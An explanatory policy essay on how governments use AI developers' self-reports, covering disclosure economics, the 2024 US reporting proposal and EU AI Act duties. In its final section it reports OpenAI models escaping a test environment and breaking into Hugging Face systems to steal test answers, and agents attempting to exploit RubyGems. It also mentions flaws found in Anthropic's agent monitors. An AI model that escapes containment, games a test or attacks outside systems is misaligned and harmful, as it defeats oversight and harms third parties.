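# What governments learn when AI developers report on their own training runs

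## What a self-report is and when it informs a government

A self-report is information that a company measures, writes up and files about its own conduct or product. Banks file self-reports about their balance sheets, drug companies about their clinical trials, and power plants about their emissions. Several governments have recently begun to require them from frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. California passed its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act in 2025, and in *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect how the state carries it out to matter for AI governance well outside California.

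A government gains from a self-report only if the report is close enough to the truth and some official decision depends on it. Economists worked out much of the relevant theory in the 1980s and 1990s with polluters, salesmen and corporate managers in mind. Most of it applies to AI with some adjustments.

### What a developer knows about a training run

A training run is the computation in which an AI model learns from data. Software feeds the model text and other data and repeatedly adjusts its weights, the very large set of numbers that make up the model, to improve its predictions. The run also includes later stages such as reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software reinforces whatever led to success. A run occupies many thousands of specialised chips, often for months. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took 90 to 100 days to train. Hardware capacity has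 grown quickly since then. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs of GPT-4's size every month.

The usual measure of a training run's size is compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) performed. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. As of mid-2026, it put the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, at roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Laws often use compute to set a reporting threshold, the level above which a company must report. Compute is convenient for this purpose because a developer can estimate it before the run starts, when there is no model yet to test. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set the threshold at 10^26 operations, and at 10^23 for models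 trained mainly on genetic sequences (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*). President Trump later revoked the order.

Outsiders mostly have to guess at these figures. In late 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, associated leading models with roughly 10^27 FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). At about the same time, Anthropic said that most of the models it released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including reinforcement learning, as the forum user backslashN (2026) and a commenter pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform*. Both statements may be true, since "most" allows for a few much larger runs. But an official with a threshold slightly above 10^26 could not tell from them which models had to be reported. Epoch AI's *Introducing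 the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total computing capacity of each of five developers, which does not reveal the size of any one run. The developers know that number, and Ritchie (2026) argues in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that they could publish it right away.

Developers also hold facts other than compute. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, lists some that exist before a run begins, including the expected dates, the names of the teams that will test the model and the weeks set aside for testing. Belfield argues that reporting them would take little extra work, because no company starts such an expensive project without first writing most of this down. More facts become available during and after the run. Kolt and colleagues would have developers report test results, safeguards and incidents,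 including near misses. The table groups the main items from both papers by the decision they could inform.

| Kind of fact | What a developer could file | A decision it could inform |
|---|---|---|
| Plans | Start and end dates, types of training data, expected capability | When government testers need staff free |
| Compute | Expected and final number of operations | Whether the run crosses a threshold for closer scrutiny |
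| Security | Location of the chips, protection of the weights, staff screening | Whether to help the company against spies or saboteurs |
| Test results | What the model could do in trials of, say, cyberattack or biological skills | Whether to seek a delay or further tests |
| Incidents | Harmful events and near misses, with their causes | Whether to warn others or change a rule |

The list is still growing. In October 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that firms also disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

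The timing of a self-report matters as much as its content. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a national database in which developers would register each qualifying model before deploying it publicly. Registration at that point is early enough to inform a decision about release but too late to inform one about the training run. It also misses internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company, which may start well before release or never lead to one.

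Belfield also suggests checking the filings against each other. Scaling laws are empirical relationships between a model's performance and the amount of compute and data used to train it, so the reported duration, compute, data and expected capability should be consistent. A mismatch would be a good reason to ask questions, but a match is weaker evidence because one company supplies all four figures and could easily calculate a consistent set if it wanted to mislead. The size and power supply of a data center are better checks because satellite images can show them.

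### Information value

The information value of a report is how much the report is expected to improve a government's decisions. It equals the expected loss from the best decision without the report minus the expected loss from the best decisions with it. The lecture notes *Unraveling* (2015) describe a noiseless source of information as one that assigns a signal to each possible state of the world, which sorts the states into groups. The sorting has value when the government would want to treat the groups differently.

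Suppose one training run in ten is dangerous. An agency can delay a run or let it proceed. A delay gives the developer time to remove the danger but causes society a loss of 1 unit. Letting a dangerous run proceed causes a loss of 8 units, and letting a safe one proceed causes no loss.

Without reports, the agency can't tell dangerous runs from safe ones. The average loss per run is 1 if it delays every run and 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 if it delays none, so it does better to delay none. If developers report honestly, the agency delays only the dangerous tenth, and the loss falls to 0.1. If they conceal half the dangerous runs, the agency delays 5% of all runs and misses another 5% that are dangerous.

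| Situation | Expected loss per run | Information value |
|---|---|---|
| No report | 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 | |
| Honest reports | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Half the dangerous runs concealed | 0.05 × 1 + 0.05 × 8 = 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Honest reports, but the agency cannot act on them | 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 | 0 |

In this example, if developers hide half the dangerous runs, the reports lose half their value. That proportion depends on the numbers. Suppose missing a dangerous run causes a loss of 20 instead of 8. An agency without reports should then delay every run, at a loss of 1 per run. Honest reports would reduce that loss by an average of 0.9 per run by showing which runs are safe to leave alone. But if developers conceal half the dangerous runs, about one in nineteen of the runs that look clean is dangerous, and letting a clean-looking run proceed carries an expected loss of about 1.05. Because this is more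 than the loss from delaying it, the agency should still delay every run, and the reports are worth nothing to it even though they disclose half the dangerous runs. The more harm a missed dangerous run would do, the more honest developers must be before a government can let runs proceed based on their reports.

The last row of the table concerns the government's side. Kolt and colleagues write that a recipient of reports needs the security to protect them, the technical competence to understand them, the resources and legal authority to respond, and enough independence to do so impartially. However good the reports it receives, an agency belongs in the last row if it lacks legal authority or if its staff cannot tell an alarming test result from a routine one.

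The calculation leaves out two goals that Kolt and colleagues give for reporting besides informing policymakers: spreading knowledge of risks and pushing developers towards safer practice. A company that knows it must file its test results may take more care before it has any results to file. That benefit could arise even if no official read the report, though it would probably fade once companies noticed that officials weren't reading.

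### When a company tells the truth

A company that weighs only its own costs will report a damaging fact if reporting costs no more than concealment is likely to cost:

r ≤ p × s

Here r is the cost to the company of reporting, p is the chance that the government catches a concealment, and s is the penalty for it. Suppose a developer's tests show that its new model is dangerous, and reporting this would cause a delay that costs the developer $40 million. With a penalty of $200 million, the developer reports if the chance of detection is at least 20 percent. With a penalty of $10 million, it conceals even if detection is certain, because the penalty is smaller than the cost of the delay. Hiring more inspectors will not help in that case, so the government has to raise the penalty or lower the cost of reporting.

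The condition comes from *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994), which asks why so much law enforcement relies on people to turn themselves in. In the paper's model, an authority examines a random share p of the population and fines each violator it finds an amount s. Violators can instead confess, pay a smaller, certain amount r, and escape examination. If the authority sets r equal to p × s, violators do no worse by confessing, breaking the law is as unattractive as before, and the authority has fewer people to examine. With 1,000 firms, 100 violators and a 20 percent examination rate, it would conduct 200 examinations without self-reporting and 180 with it, because it would select only from the 900 firms that reported nothing. Self-reporting has a second benefit when people dislike risk, because those who confess pay a known amount instead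 of risking a larger fine.

An agency should therefore focus its examinations on firms that report no violations. When Kaplow and Shavell extend the model to violations of differing severity, the optimal examination rate is highest for those who report no violation and falls to zero for those who admit the most severe ones. If an agency instead concentrates on companies that report violations and accepts clean reports without checking them, it removes the incentive to report violations.

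The incentive to report weakens further when examiners miss violations, because the expected penalty for concealment falls by the share they miss. In the example above, a 30 percent chance of examination and a $200 million penalty put the expected cost of concealment at $60 million, which is enough to deter it. If examiners miss half the violations, the expected cost falls to $30 million and the developer conceals. This matters a good deal for AI, where an inspector may need access to internal systems, and considerable skill, to recognise a problem at all.

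In the model, everyone reports truthfully under the best scheme. Kaplow and Shavell offer several explanations for why this doesn't happen in practice. The discount for confessing may be too small. Some people underestimate the risk of being caught or do not realise they have broken a rule, and others have good reason to think nobody will catch them.

I think the most important difference between their setting and AI is who controls r. Kaplow and Shavell's authority sets r itself, because r is a fine, but much of a frontier developer's r is outside the government's control. Kolt and colleagues name the loss of trade secrets, damage to reputation, exposure to lawsuits, and the fear of being the only company to disclose. They suggest measures against each, such as showing commercially sensitive details only to the government and protecting companies from liability arising from their own reports.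 The cost of a delay is harder to remove. The agency in the worked example gains value from reports by delaying dangerous runs, and those delays give developers a reason to hide the runs. If the agency promised never to act on a report, it could expect more candid reports but would gain nothing from them.

### What silence reveals

In another, much more hopeful line of theory, companies disclose bad news even without a penalty for withholding it. Economists call this argument unraveling. Suppose that ten companies have safety scores from 1 to 10, with 10 the safest, that each can prove its score, and that a regulator assumes any silent company is average, at 5.5. The companies with scores of 6 or more gain by publishing. After they publish, the silent companies average only 3, so those with scores of 4 and 5 also gain by publishing. The average among the silent then falls to 2, so the company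 with a 3 publishes, followed by the company with a 2. Only the company with the lowest score stays silent, and the regulator can infer its score from that.

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proved a general version and credited an essentially identical argument to a 1980 working paper by Sanford Grossman. In Milgrom's model, a salesman has a set of facts about a product and may withhold any of them but may not lie. The buyer knows what the salesman wants and draws conclusions accordingly. In every equilibrium where the buyer responds sensibly to whatever the salesman reveals, the salesman reveals everything that bears on the purchase. Milgrom mentions a regulated firm and its regulator as another instance of the same game.

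If this held for AI, governments would hardly need reporting laws. They could wait for developers to publish and assume that anything unpublished was bad. But the argument needs strong assumptions, as Milgrom acknowledges. The buyer must be able to verify each fact the salesman reports, as well as his claim to have reported everything he knows. Disclosure must also cost nothing. Belfield notes that developers may regard compute figures as commercially sensitive, because rivals could use them to work out costs and performance. A developer may therefore withhold these figures for reasons unrelated to danger.

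Managers sometimes stay silent even when disclosure would not harm the business, which is puzzling. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examines managers who withhold news that would move the share price without affecting future earnings. Dye's explanation is that investors cannot tell whether a silent manager has any news, so unraveling stops partway.

Suppose, in the example with ten scores, that there is an even chance a company never ran the test and so has no score to publish. Silence is then less suspicious, because half of all companies have an innocent reason for it. Companies end up publishing scores of 5 and above and withholding scores from 1 to 4. The regulator rates a silent company at about 4.6, which is low but still better than a company with a true score of 1 would get by publishing. Two in seven of the silent companies are hiding a bad result, and the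 regulator cannot distinguish them from those that never ran the test.

A regulator who hears nothing from an AI developer about a model's skill at cyberattacks cannot tell whether the company tested and disliked the result or never tested. A law that requires companies to file whatever results they have does not solve this problem and can make it worse. Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose safety tests may deter some developers from testing rigorously. If the law also requires the tests, companies can no longer use a lack of results as an excuse, but the regulator still does not know how hard they tried.

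### Three kinds of error

Kolt and colleagues observe that misreporting can be inadvertent or deliberate, and that a report can be inaccurate or merely incomplete. Separating falsehood, selective truth and honest mismeasurement is useful for judging a reporting regime because they call for different remedies.

A falsehood is a statement that the company knows to be wrong, such as a filing of 9 × 10^25 FLOP for a run that the company recorded internally as 2 × 10^26. The condition r ≤ p × s applies directly to falsehoods, and penalties and inspections can deter them.

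Selective truth consists of accurate statements that mislead because of what the company leaves out. Milgrom also shows that if a buyer can take in only a limited number of facts, there is an equilibrium in which the salesman always presents the most favorable ones. Similarly, a developer that has run 40 safety tests might submit only its five best results to a regulator with time to read about five. The regulator can infer that the other 35 went no better than the worst of these five, but only if it knows how many tests were run. A fine for false statements would not deter this, because every statement is true. It would help to have a record, made in advance, of the tests the company intends to run.

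Honest mismeasurement occurs when a company reports what it believes and is wrong. Kaplow and Shavell's example is a firm that does not know that one of its chemicals is a regulated toxic substance. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) gives a closer example. In March 2026, a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. A candid filing from Anthropic a month earlier would have omitted them. The same problem arises with incidents, because a company cannot report one during the detection lag, the time between the event and the company's discovery of it.

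Inaccurate tests can do about as much damage as dishonesty. In the earlier example, the agency loses 8 for each dangerous run it misses. If every developer is honest but the tests miss one dangerous run in five and wrongly flag one safe run in five, the agency delays 26 runs in 100 and misses 2, for an expected loss of 0.42 per run. The loss was 0.45 when developers deliberately concealed half the dangerous runs. A larger penalty may push a company to measure more carefully, but it cannot correct a test that is inaccurate even when used carefully.

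A regulator who sees a reported figure has to guess what kind of error it contains. A compute total that omits reinforcement learning could be a lie, a convenient reading of a vague rule, or an oversight. Anthropic's statement about its 2026 models shows how easily such doubt arises, because only a later clarification established that the figure covered all of training.

### Five tests for a reporting regime

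These considerations suggest five tests, which apply equally well to a bank's filings and to an AI developer's.

- Completeness. Do the filings cover all the runs, tests and incidents that the rule is supposed to reach? This takes some outside count of what there was to report, and often no such count exists.
- Accuracy. How close are the reported figures to the best independent measurement? A regime can do well on completeness and badly here, if everyone files and the numbers are poor.
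- Gaming. What can a company do to look better, or to avoid filing, without breaking the rule? Keeping a run just under a reporting threshold is one possibility, and choosing an easier version of a test is another.
- Checking. Who can compare a report with evidence that the company does not control, and how often do they do it? Nuclear plants, banks and meat producers have inspectors on site, as Charnock and colleagues point out. For AI this is only beginning: in December 2026 the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, reported.
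- Use. What did the government do differently because of the report? A delayed run, a request for further tests or a revised rule would all count. Receiving and storing the filing would not, and where filings are confidential that may be all that an outsider can confirm.

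## The US training-run reports of 2024

The United States was the first country to make developers report on their training runs. On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to begin collecting reports on "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that do well, or could easily be modified to do well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

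The reporting clause (Federal Register, 2023) required companies to describe the training they were doing or planning, who held the model weights, and how they protected the training and the weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to find a model's flaws and dangerous abilities. Until the government issued guidance on such tests, companies had to include any results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence events, and a model's ability to copy itself. Owners of large computing clusters, the groups of linked machines on which developers train models, had to report the clusters' location and computing power.

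Biden's legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to secure military supplies for the Korean War. Section 705 of the Act lets the president demand information from companies. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security has mostly used it for one-off surveys of industries that matter to defense. One of these surveys, in 1994, covered artificial intelligence (Bullock, 2024, *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*).

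The bureau sent its new mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline, to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. Ben Buchanan, a White House adviser, said in an interview published in Carrier Management (2024) that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public". Few details became public. *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting*, written by lawyers at Mayer Brown and published on Mondaq, says that the White House's January announcement "now appears" to have referred to a survey, based on a notice the bureau published in September.

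### The proposed quarterly procedure

That notice, in the Federal Register (2024), proposed to replace the single survey with regular reports. Two activities would trigger them:

- conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations
- acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second and networking faster than 300 gigabits per second.

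A cluster at the second threshold could in principle complete a training run at the first threshold in under 12 days. The executive order had used a lower networking speed, 100 gigabits per second, and counted only machines in a single data center. The proposal dropped the single-site requirement, so a cluster spread over several buildings could count if the links between them were fast enough.

| Step | What the company files | Deadline |
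|---|---|---|
| Notice | Qualifying activities, including any planned for the next six months | April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15 |
| Answers | Replies to the bureau's questions about training, security, weights and red-team results | 30 days after the questions arrive |
| Corrections | A new version of any filing the bureau finds incomplete | 14 days, repeated until the filing is complete |
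| Clarifications | Replies to further questions about the answers | 7 days, unless the company asks for more time |
| Nothing to report | A statement that the company has no qualifying activities | Each quarter, for seven quarters after its last notice of activities |

Suppose a developer planned in March to start a large run on August 1. It would have to list the run in its April 15 notice. If the bureau sent questions a week later, the answers would be due on May 22, and a round of clarifications could be over by early June. Officials would then have about eight weeks before the run began. But if the developer decided on April 20 to start a run on July 1, the first notice covering it would be due on July 15, two weeks after the run began.

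A company that files nothing may have no training run, or may have failed to report one. The "nothing to report" filings reduce this ambiguity because a company that denies having a run makes a statement that can be false. Bullock notes that the rule would have carried civil and criminal penalties for noncompliance. After seven such denials in a row, the company could stop filing, and its silence would become ambiguous again.

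The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that they would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the reports. That is an average of 333 hours per company if all 15 report and 1,000 if five do, though the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) took it to mean at most 333. The Chamber's members thought the estimate too low, because each report would need work from the teams responsible for computing, model development, testing, sales forecasts and legal advice.

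### What the government could have learned

Officials would have received a list of the largest training runs American companies planned for the next six months, which no outsider had. They would also have learned where the big clusters were and how the companies guarded their model weights. The bureau's questions "may not be limited to" the listed topics, so it could have asked about internal deployment or anything else it considered important. Bullock expected much of the benefit to come from the staff learning through practice what to ask and how to interpret the answers.

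It is less clear what the government would have done with the information. The bureau said it would use the reports to decide whether to stimulate the development of certain models, which models were secure enough for defense products, and whether to invest in countering dangerous capabilities. An early warning that a model was good at finding software vulnerabilities could have given the government time to strengthen its own networks. But the proposal did not let the bureau delay a run or a release, and it did not set the safety bar that Buchanan had said companies needed to meet before release. Saif Khan, a Commerce Department adviser, had already denied that the department saw its use of the Act "as an approval process", according to Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023).

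The bureau would also have had trouble telling whether the answers were true. Section 705 allows the government to inspect a company's books, records and premises and to take sworn testimony. The notice quotes these powers, but the procedure relies entirely on written answers, and the 14-day corrections were for incomplete filings, not false ones. A company considering a lie could not have ruled out an inspection, but none were planned, so the chance of detection would have depended largely on leaks and on contradictions between filings.

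Cluster reports would have helped a little, because a cloud company that rented machines to a developer would have reported the cluster separately. Its report would have shown that someone had the capacity for a large run, but not whether anyone had carried one out. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked the bureau in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024) to go further and have developers name the hardware they used for each run and chip makers report large sales. The sales reports would give officials evidence from a company other than the developer.

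Companies could also report test results truthfully but selectively. Chaudhry observes that they usually report mean or median results, although for a risk such as a biological attack the rare extreme result may be the important one. The institute therefore asked for raw data, including outliers, and for anonymous profiles of the testers showing their expertise and any financial ties to the developer. It also proposed a confidential channel through which employees could contact the bureau. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the think tank IAPS, makes a similar suggestion for staff and third parties. None of these measures would have produced results for tests that companies had not run, and neither the order nor the proposal required companies to run tests.

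The quarterly schedule also allowed long delays in disclosure. A developer that answered the July questions in mid-August and discovered a dangerous ability the next day could have waited until mid-November to disclose it. Its next notice was due on October 15, and it then had up to 30 days to answer the questions that followed. Chaudhry proposed requiring developers to report unforeseen abilities within a week of discovering them.

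### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

Republicans objected to the order's legal basis almost at once. Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers said, in the Axios report, that the order "moves us into a permission based approval process", the charge Khan was answering. A U.S. House hearing opened with a complaint that companies would have to hand over sensitive test results and a question about what this had to do with defense production. In June 2024 Representative Jay Obernolte asked Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo the same question. She replied that AI, semiconductors, data centers and drones were now part of defense even though they were not "tanks and missiles", according to Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024). The foundation, a libertarian group, thought her answer missed the point because the Act exists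 to remedy shortages and there was no shortage of AI.

Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, develops this into a full legal argument. Section 705 covers information that is "necessary or appropriate" to the enforcement or administration of the Act, so the information has to serve one of the Act's purposes. Mehra takes these to be the supply and protection of things the national defense needs, and finds that past presidents mostly used the Act for tangible needs such as minerals, fuel and vaccines. Mehra sees reports on AI models as more like preparation for future regulation. A court might also have applied the major questions doctrine, under which judges hesitate to read powers of great economic or political significance into a statute that does not clearly grant them.

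Bullock replies that the Act defines national defense broadly enough to include critical infrastructure and doesn't limit surveys to a single occasion. Presidents of both parties have used the Act outside the defense industry, such as to supply California with natural gas during the energy crisis of 2000 and 2001. That example counts against the claim that the Act is only for wartime, but it gives little support for applying the Act to AI, because the Act's definition of national defense explicitly mentions energy.

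The one-off survey seems to have had a fairly strong legal basis, since Section 705 expressly allows studies of what American industry can contribute to defense. Much of Mehra's case relies on the order's concern with matters such as discrimination and the labeling of AI content, but the reporting clause has its own stated purpose, the availability of reliable AI, including for defense and critical infrastructure. Indefinite quarterly reporting was harder to defend because it had no clear precedent. Even so, Mehra accepts that a president could probably require AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities if the order addressed specific foreign threats and concrete defense needs. The bureau's notice partly met that condition by giving examples of military equipment and cyberattacks.

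No court settled the question. Bullock thought any lawsuit would probably have to come from a leading developer, and none of them objected to mandatory reporting in principle. The Act's reach over AI became controversial again in 2026, when the Institute for Law & AI published commentary on whether the Pentagon could use another part of the Act, the power to allocate goods, to obtain Anthropic's models without the company's restrictions on their use.

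### Secrecy, frequency and the threshold

Companies and their trade associations mostly objected to the details. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) wanted the bureau to withdraw the rule, partly because of the risk to proprietary information. The bureau answered that section 705 already forbids officials to disclose what they collect unless the president finds that secrecy would harm the national defense. CCIA (2024), a trade association for technology companies, welcomed this protection but wanted the rule to state explicitly that the reports were exempt from Freedom of Information Act requests. OpenAI also asked for a limit on how the government could use the information, according to Bullock's summary of its comments.

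A legal ban on disclosure does not prevent theft. CCIA objected that companies would have to file by email, and asked the Bureau of Industry and Security to set out its security measures and collect no more than it needed. The proposal required email for the quarterly notices, which would themselves have revealed companies' plans, but did not specify how companies would send the more detailed answers. The bureau could have offered a more secure method with little effort. Its cover letter for an earlier survey had directed companies to a secure portal run by the Census Bureau.

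The Chamber also asked for annual rather than quarterly reports, CCIA for annual or semiannual ones, and Anthropic for semiannual ones. CCIA argued that quarterly reports would burden the bureau too, since its staff would have to review a lot of material quickly. But less frequent filing would have given the government less information about planned runs. Each notice covered the following six months, so any given date would fall under two successive notices with quarterly filing but only one with semiannual filing. With annual filing and the same six-month horizon, a company could plan and start a run in the second half of the reporting year without giving any advance notice.

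Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected to using computing thresholds as the trigger for reporting. CCIA wanted consistent guidance on how to measure compute and a clearer definition of a training run. The proposal did specify that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, and it included later stages of training such as reinforcement learning from human feedback.

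A more serious problem was that developers keep learning to build equally capable models with less compute, as Chaudhry notes. The executive order required the Secretary of Commerce to update the thresholds regularly, which was a reasonable solution if the department kept up. In September 2024 the bureau believed that 10^26 operations was more than had been used to train "all or virtually all models in use", so the rule would at first have applied mainly to future models. According to Anthropic, an unchanged threshold would have missed most of the models it released in 2026.

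### What became of the answers

Companies answered the January survey. Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* describes initial responses from major AI developers and providers of computing power. On the order's first anniversary, the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments in the Year* (2024) announced that companies had told the Commerce Department about their red-team results, plans to train powerful models, and large computing clusters. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) repeats the statement almost word for word.

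Neither announcement gives the number of companies, the models they tested or any test results. The bureau thought that virtually no model in use exceeded 10^26 operations, so the results may have come from smaller models or from ones still in development. Neither announcement mentions a decision that the answers changed, apart from the proposal to collect more of them. Outsiders could not easily find out more. The cover letter for the bureau's earlier survey told companies that even the fact of their participation was exempt from Freedom of Information Act requests.

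President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and the bureau never issued a final rule. There seems to be no public record of whether it kept, used or destroyed the answers. Section 705 does not depend on Biden's order, so its ban on disclosure should still protect any that remain. The bureau also kept its general power to conduct surveys. In a later Federal Register notice, it sought to continue its mandatory survey program under the same clearance it had planned to use for the AI reports. When the White House returned to early oversight of advanced models in 2026, it began with a voluntary arrangement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

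## Notifications and model reports to the European Union

The European Union wrote developers' reporting duties into a statute, the AI Act, so a new leader cannot quickly cancel them the way President Trump cancelled the ones Biden had imposed. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2, 2025. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, gained the power to enforce them a year later. For models on the market before August 2025, enforcement starts in August 2027, according to PPC Land.

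Developers of models with "systemic risk" have the heaviest duties. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes this as a risk of large-scale harm, for example from biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control over an AI. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belongs in this class. This threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's order. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above the European threshold.

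Suppose a developer decides on March 2 to train a model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP. It starts the run on May 1 and releases the model in Europe on November 9. The Act and a voluntary rulebook called the Code of Practice together call for up to four kinds of document about this model.

| Document | Main contents | When the AI Office receives it | Who else may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | Evidence that the model meets the threshold, plus any argument that it is harmless | Within two weeks of the developer meeting the threshold or learning that it will | The public gets only a list of models |
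| Technical documentation | Design, training data, compute, energy use, test results | When it asks | National authorities on request; companies building on the model get a shorter version |
| Safety and security model report (Code signatories only) | Risks found, tests, safeguards, reasons for release | By release, or up to 15 business days later | The public may get a summary |
| Serious-incident report | Events, causes, corrective measures | Within 2 to 15 days under the Code | National authorities where appropriate |

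### Notice of a training run

The European Commission's *Article 52*, the official text of the notification rule, gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission from the day its model meets the threshold or "it becomes known that it will be met". The decision in March starts that period, so this developer must notify the Commission by March 16, more than six weeks before training begins. A deadline tied to the decision avoids the gaps that quarterly filing left in the proposed American rule, but only the developer knows when it learned that its model would meet the threshold. A company that plans a run just below 10^25 FLOP and extends it in July has a defensible case for notifying in July.

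The developer has to show in its notification that the model meets the threshold. In practice, this means estimating compute, for which the Commission has published a method. The developer does not have to describe its security or predict what the model will be able to do. The AI Office learns that a large run is coming and who is conducting it, which helps it plan its work, but it learns little about how dangerous the model might be.

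A developer may also argue that its model, "exceptionally", poses no systemic risk despite its size. The developer bears the burden of proof, and if the Commission finds the arguments too weak, it rejects them and the full duties apply. In March there is no model to test yet, so any argument has to rest on the design, such as an unusually narrow set of training data. If the Commission accepted a bad argument, the developer would no longer have to report serious incidents or meet the extra safety duties, and the Commission would lose the filings most likely to expose the error.

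The Commission can also classify a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, even if the model is below the threshold. This lets officials reach a small but capable model without changing the threshold, though they still have to find out that it exists. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

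The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it current, while protecting trade secrets. As of early December 2026, neither the list nor a count of notifications seems to be public. Outsiders therefore cannot compare the models that developers reported with the 30 or more that Epoch AI found, or tell whether any developer failed to notify the Commission.

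### The technical file and the model report

The technical documentation is the fullest account of the training run. The Act requires it to cover the model's architecture and number of parameters, how the developer trained it and on what data, and the compute, time and energy used. For models with systemic risk, it must also include the methods and results of safety tests. But the developer keeps this file and sends it to the AI Office only on request. The duty still has some value before any request, because a company required to keep a record finds it harder to claim later that it has none.

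Developers that signed the Code also send a safety and security model report. It describes the model and its expected uses, the systemic risks the developer identified, the tests it ran and the safeguards it added. The developer must also explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what would make that reasoning fail. This explanation could be the most useful part for a regulator, who can compare it with what happens after release.

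The Code makes selective reporting harder. For each relevant test, the developer includes at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and supplies more if the AI Office asks. It also attaches any available reports from outside evaluators, and may redact passages only where national security law requires it. These requirements do not establish how hard the developer looked for dangerous abilities or whether the tests are sound.

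The report is due when the developer releases the model. If a developer releases a model on November 9, the AI Office can accept an interim report that day and wait until November 30 for the full one, provided it considers the developer to be acting in good faith. By then people across Europe may have been using the model for three weeks. The report can inform a decision to restrict or recall the model, but it usually arrives too late to affect the decision to release it.

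Internal deployment is a bigger gap. If the developer's own engineers start using the model in September, the AI Office receives no model report until November. If the developer keeps the model inside its American offices, it may never have to submit one.

### Reports of serious incidents

Developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. The Commission's published template for these reports includes a statement that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That should slightly reduce the legal risk of reporting candidly, but not the risk to a developer's reputation.

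The Code adds deadlines, which *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) sets out for laboratory staff. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Unresolved incidents require an update at least every four weeks, and a final report is due within 60 days of resolution. The initial reporting periods start only when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, so they do not shorten the delay in detection.

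What counts as serious is less clear. The definition quoted by DLA Piper (2025) covers events that lead to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental-rights law. The firm also reports broad industry criticism that many of these terms are vague or undefined. A near miss would probably fall outside the definition, even if it revealed as much about a model as an accident.

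Several incidents in 2026 tested the rule. In July, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking (The Next Web, *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*). OpenAI reported this to the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch consider the incident reportable but warn that future ones may not be (*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, 2026).

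OpenAI filed no report on two other incidents, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. In one, its agents turned a German-language website into a makeshift discussion forum. In the other, they targeted the online software registry RubyGems in May. Independent security researchers disclosed the RubyGems incident in September and said the agents had tried to exploit a software vulnerability. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim.

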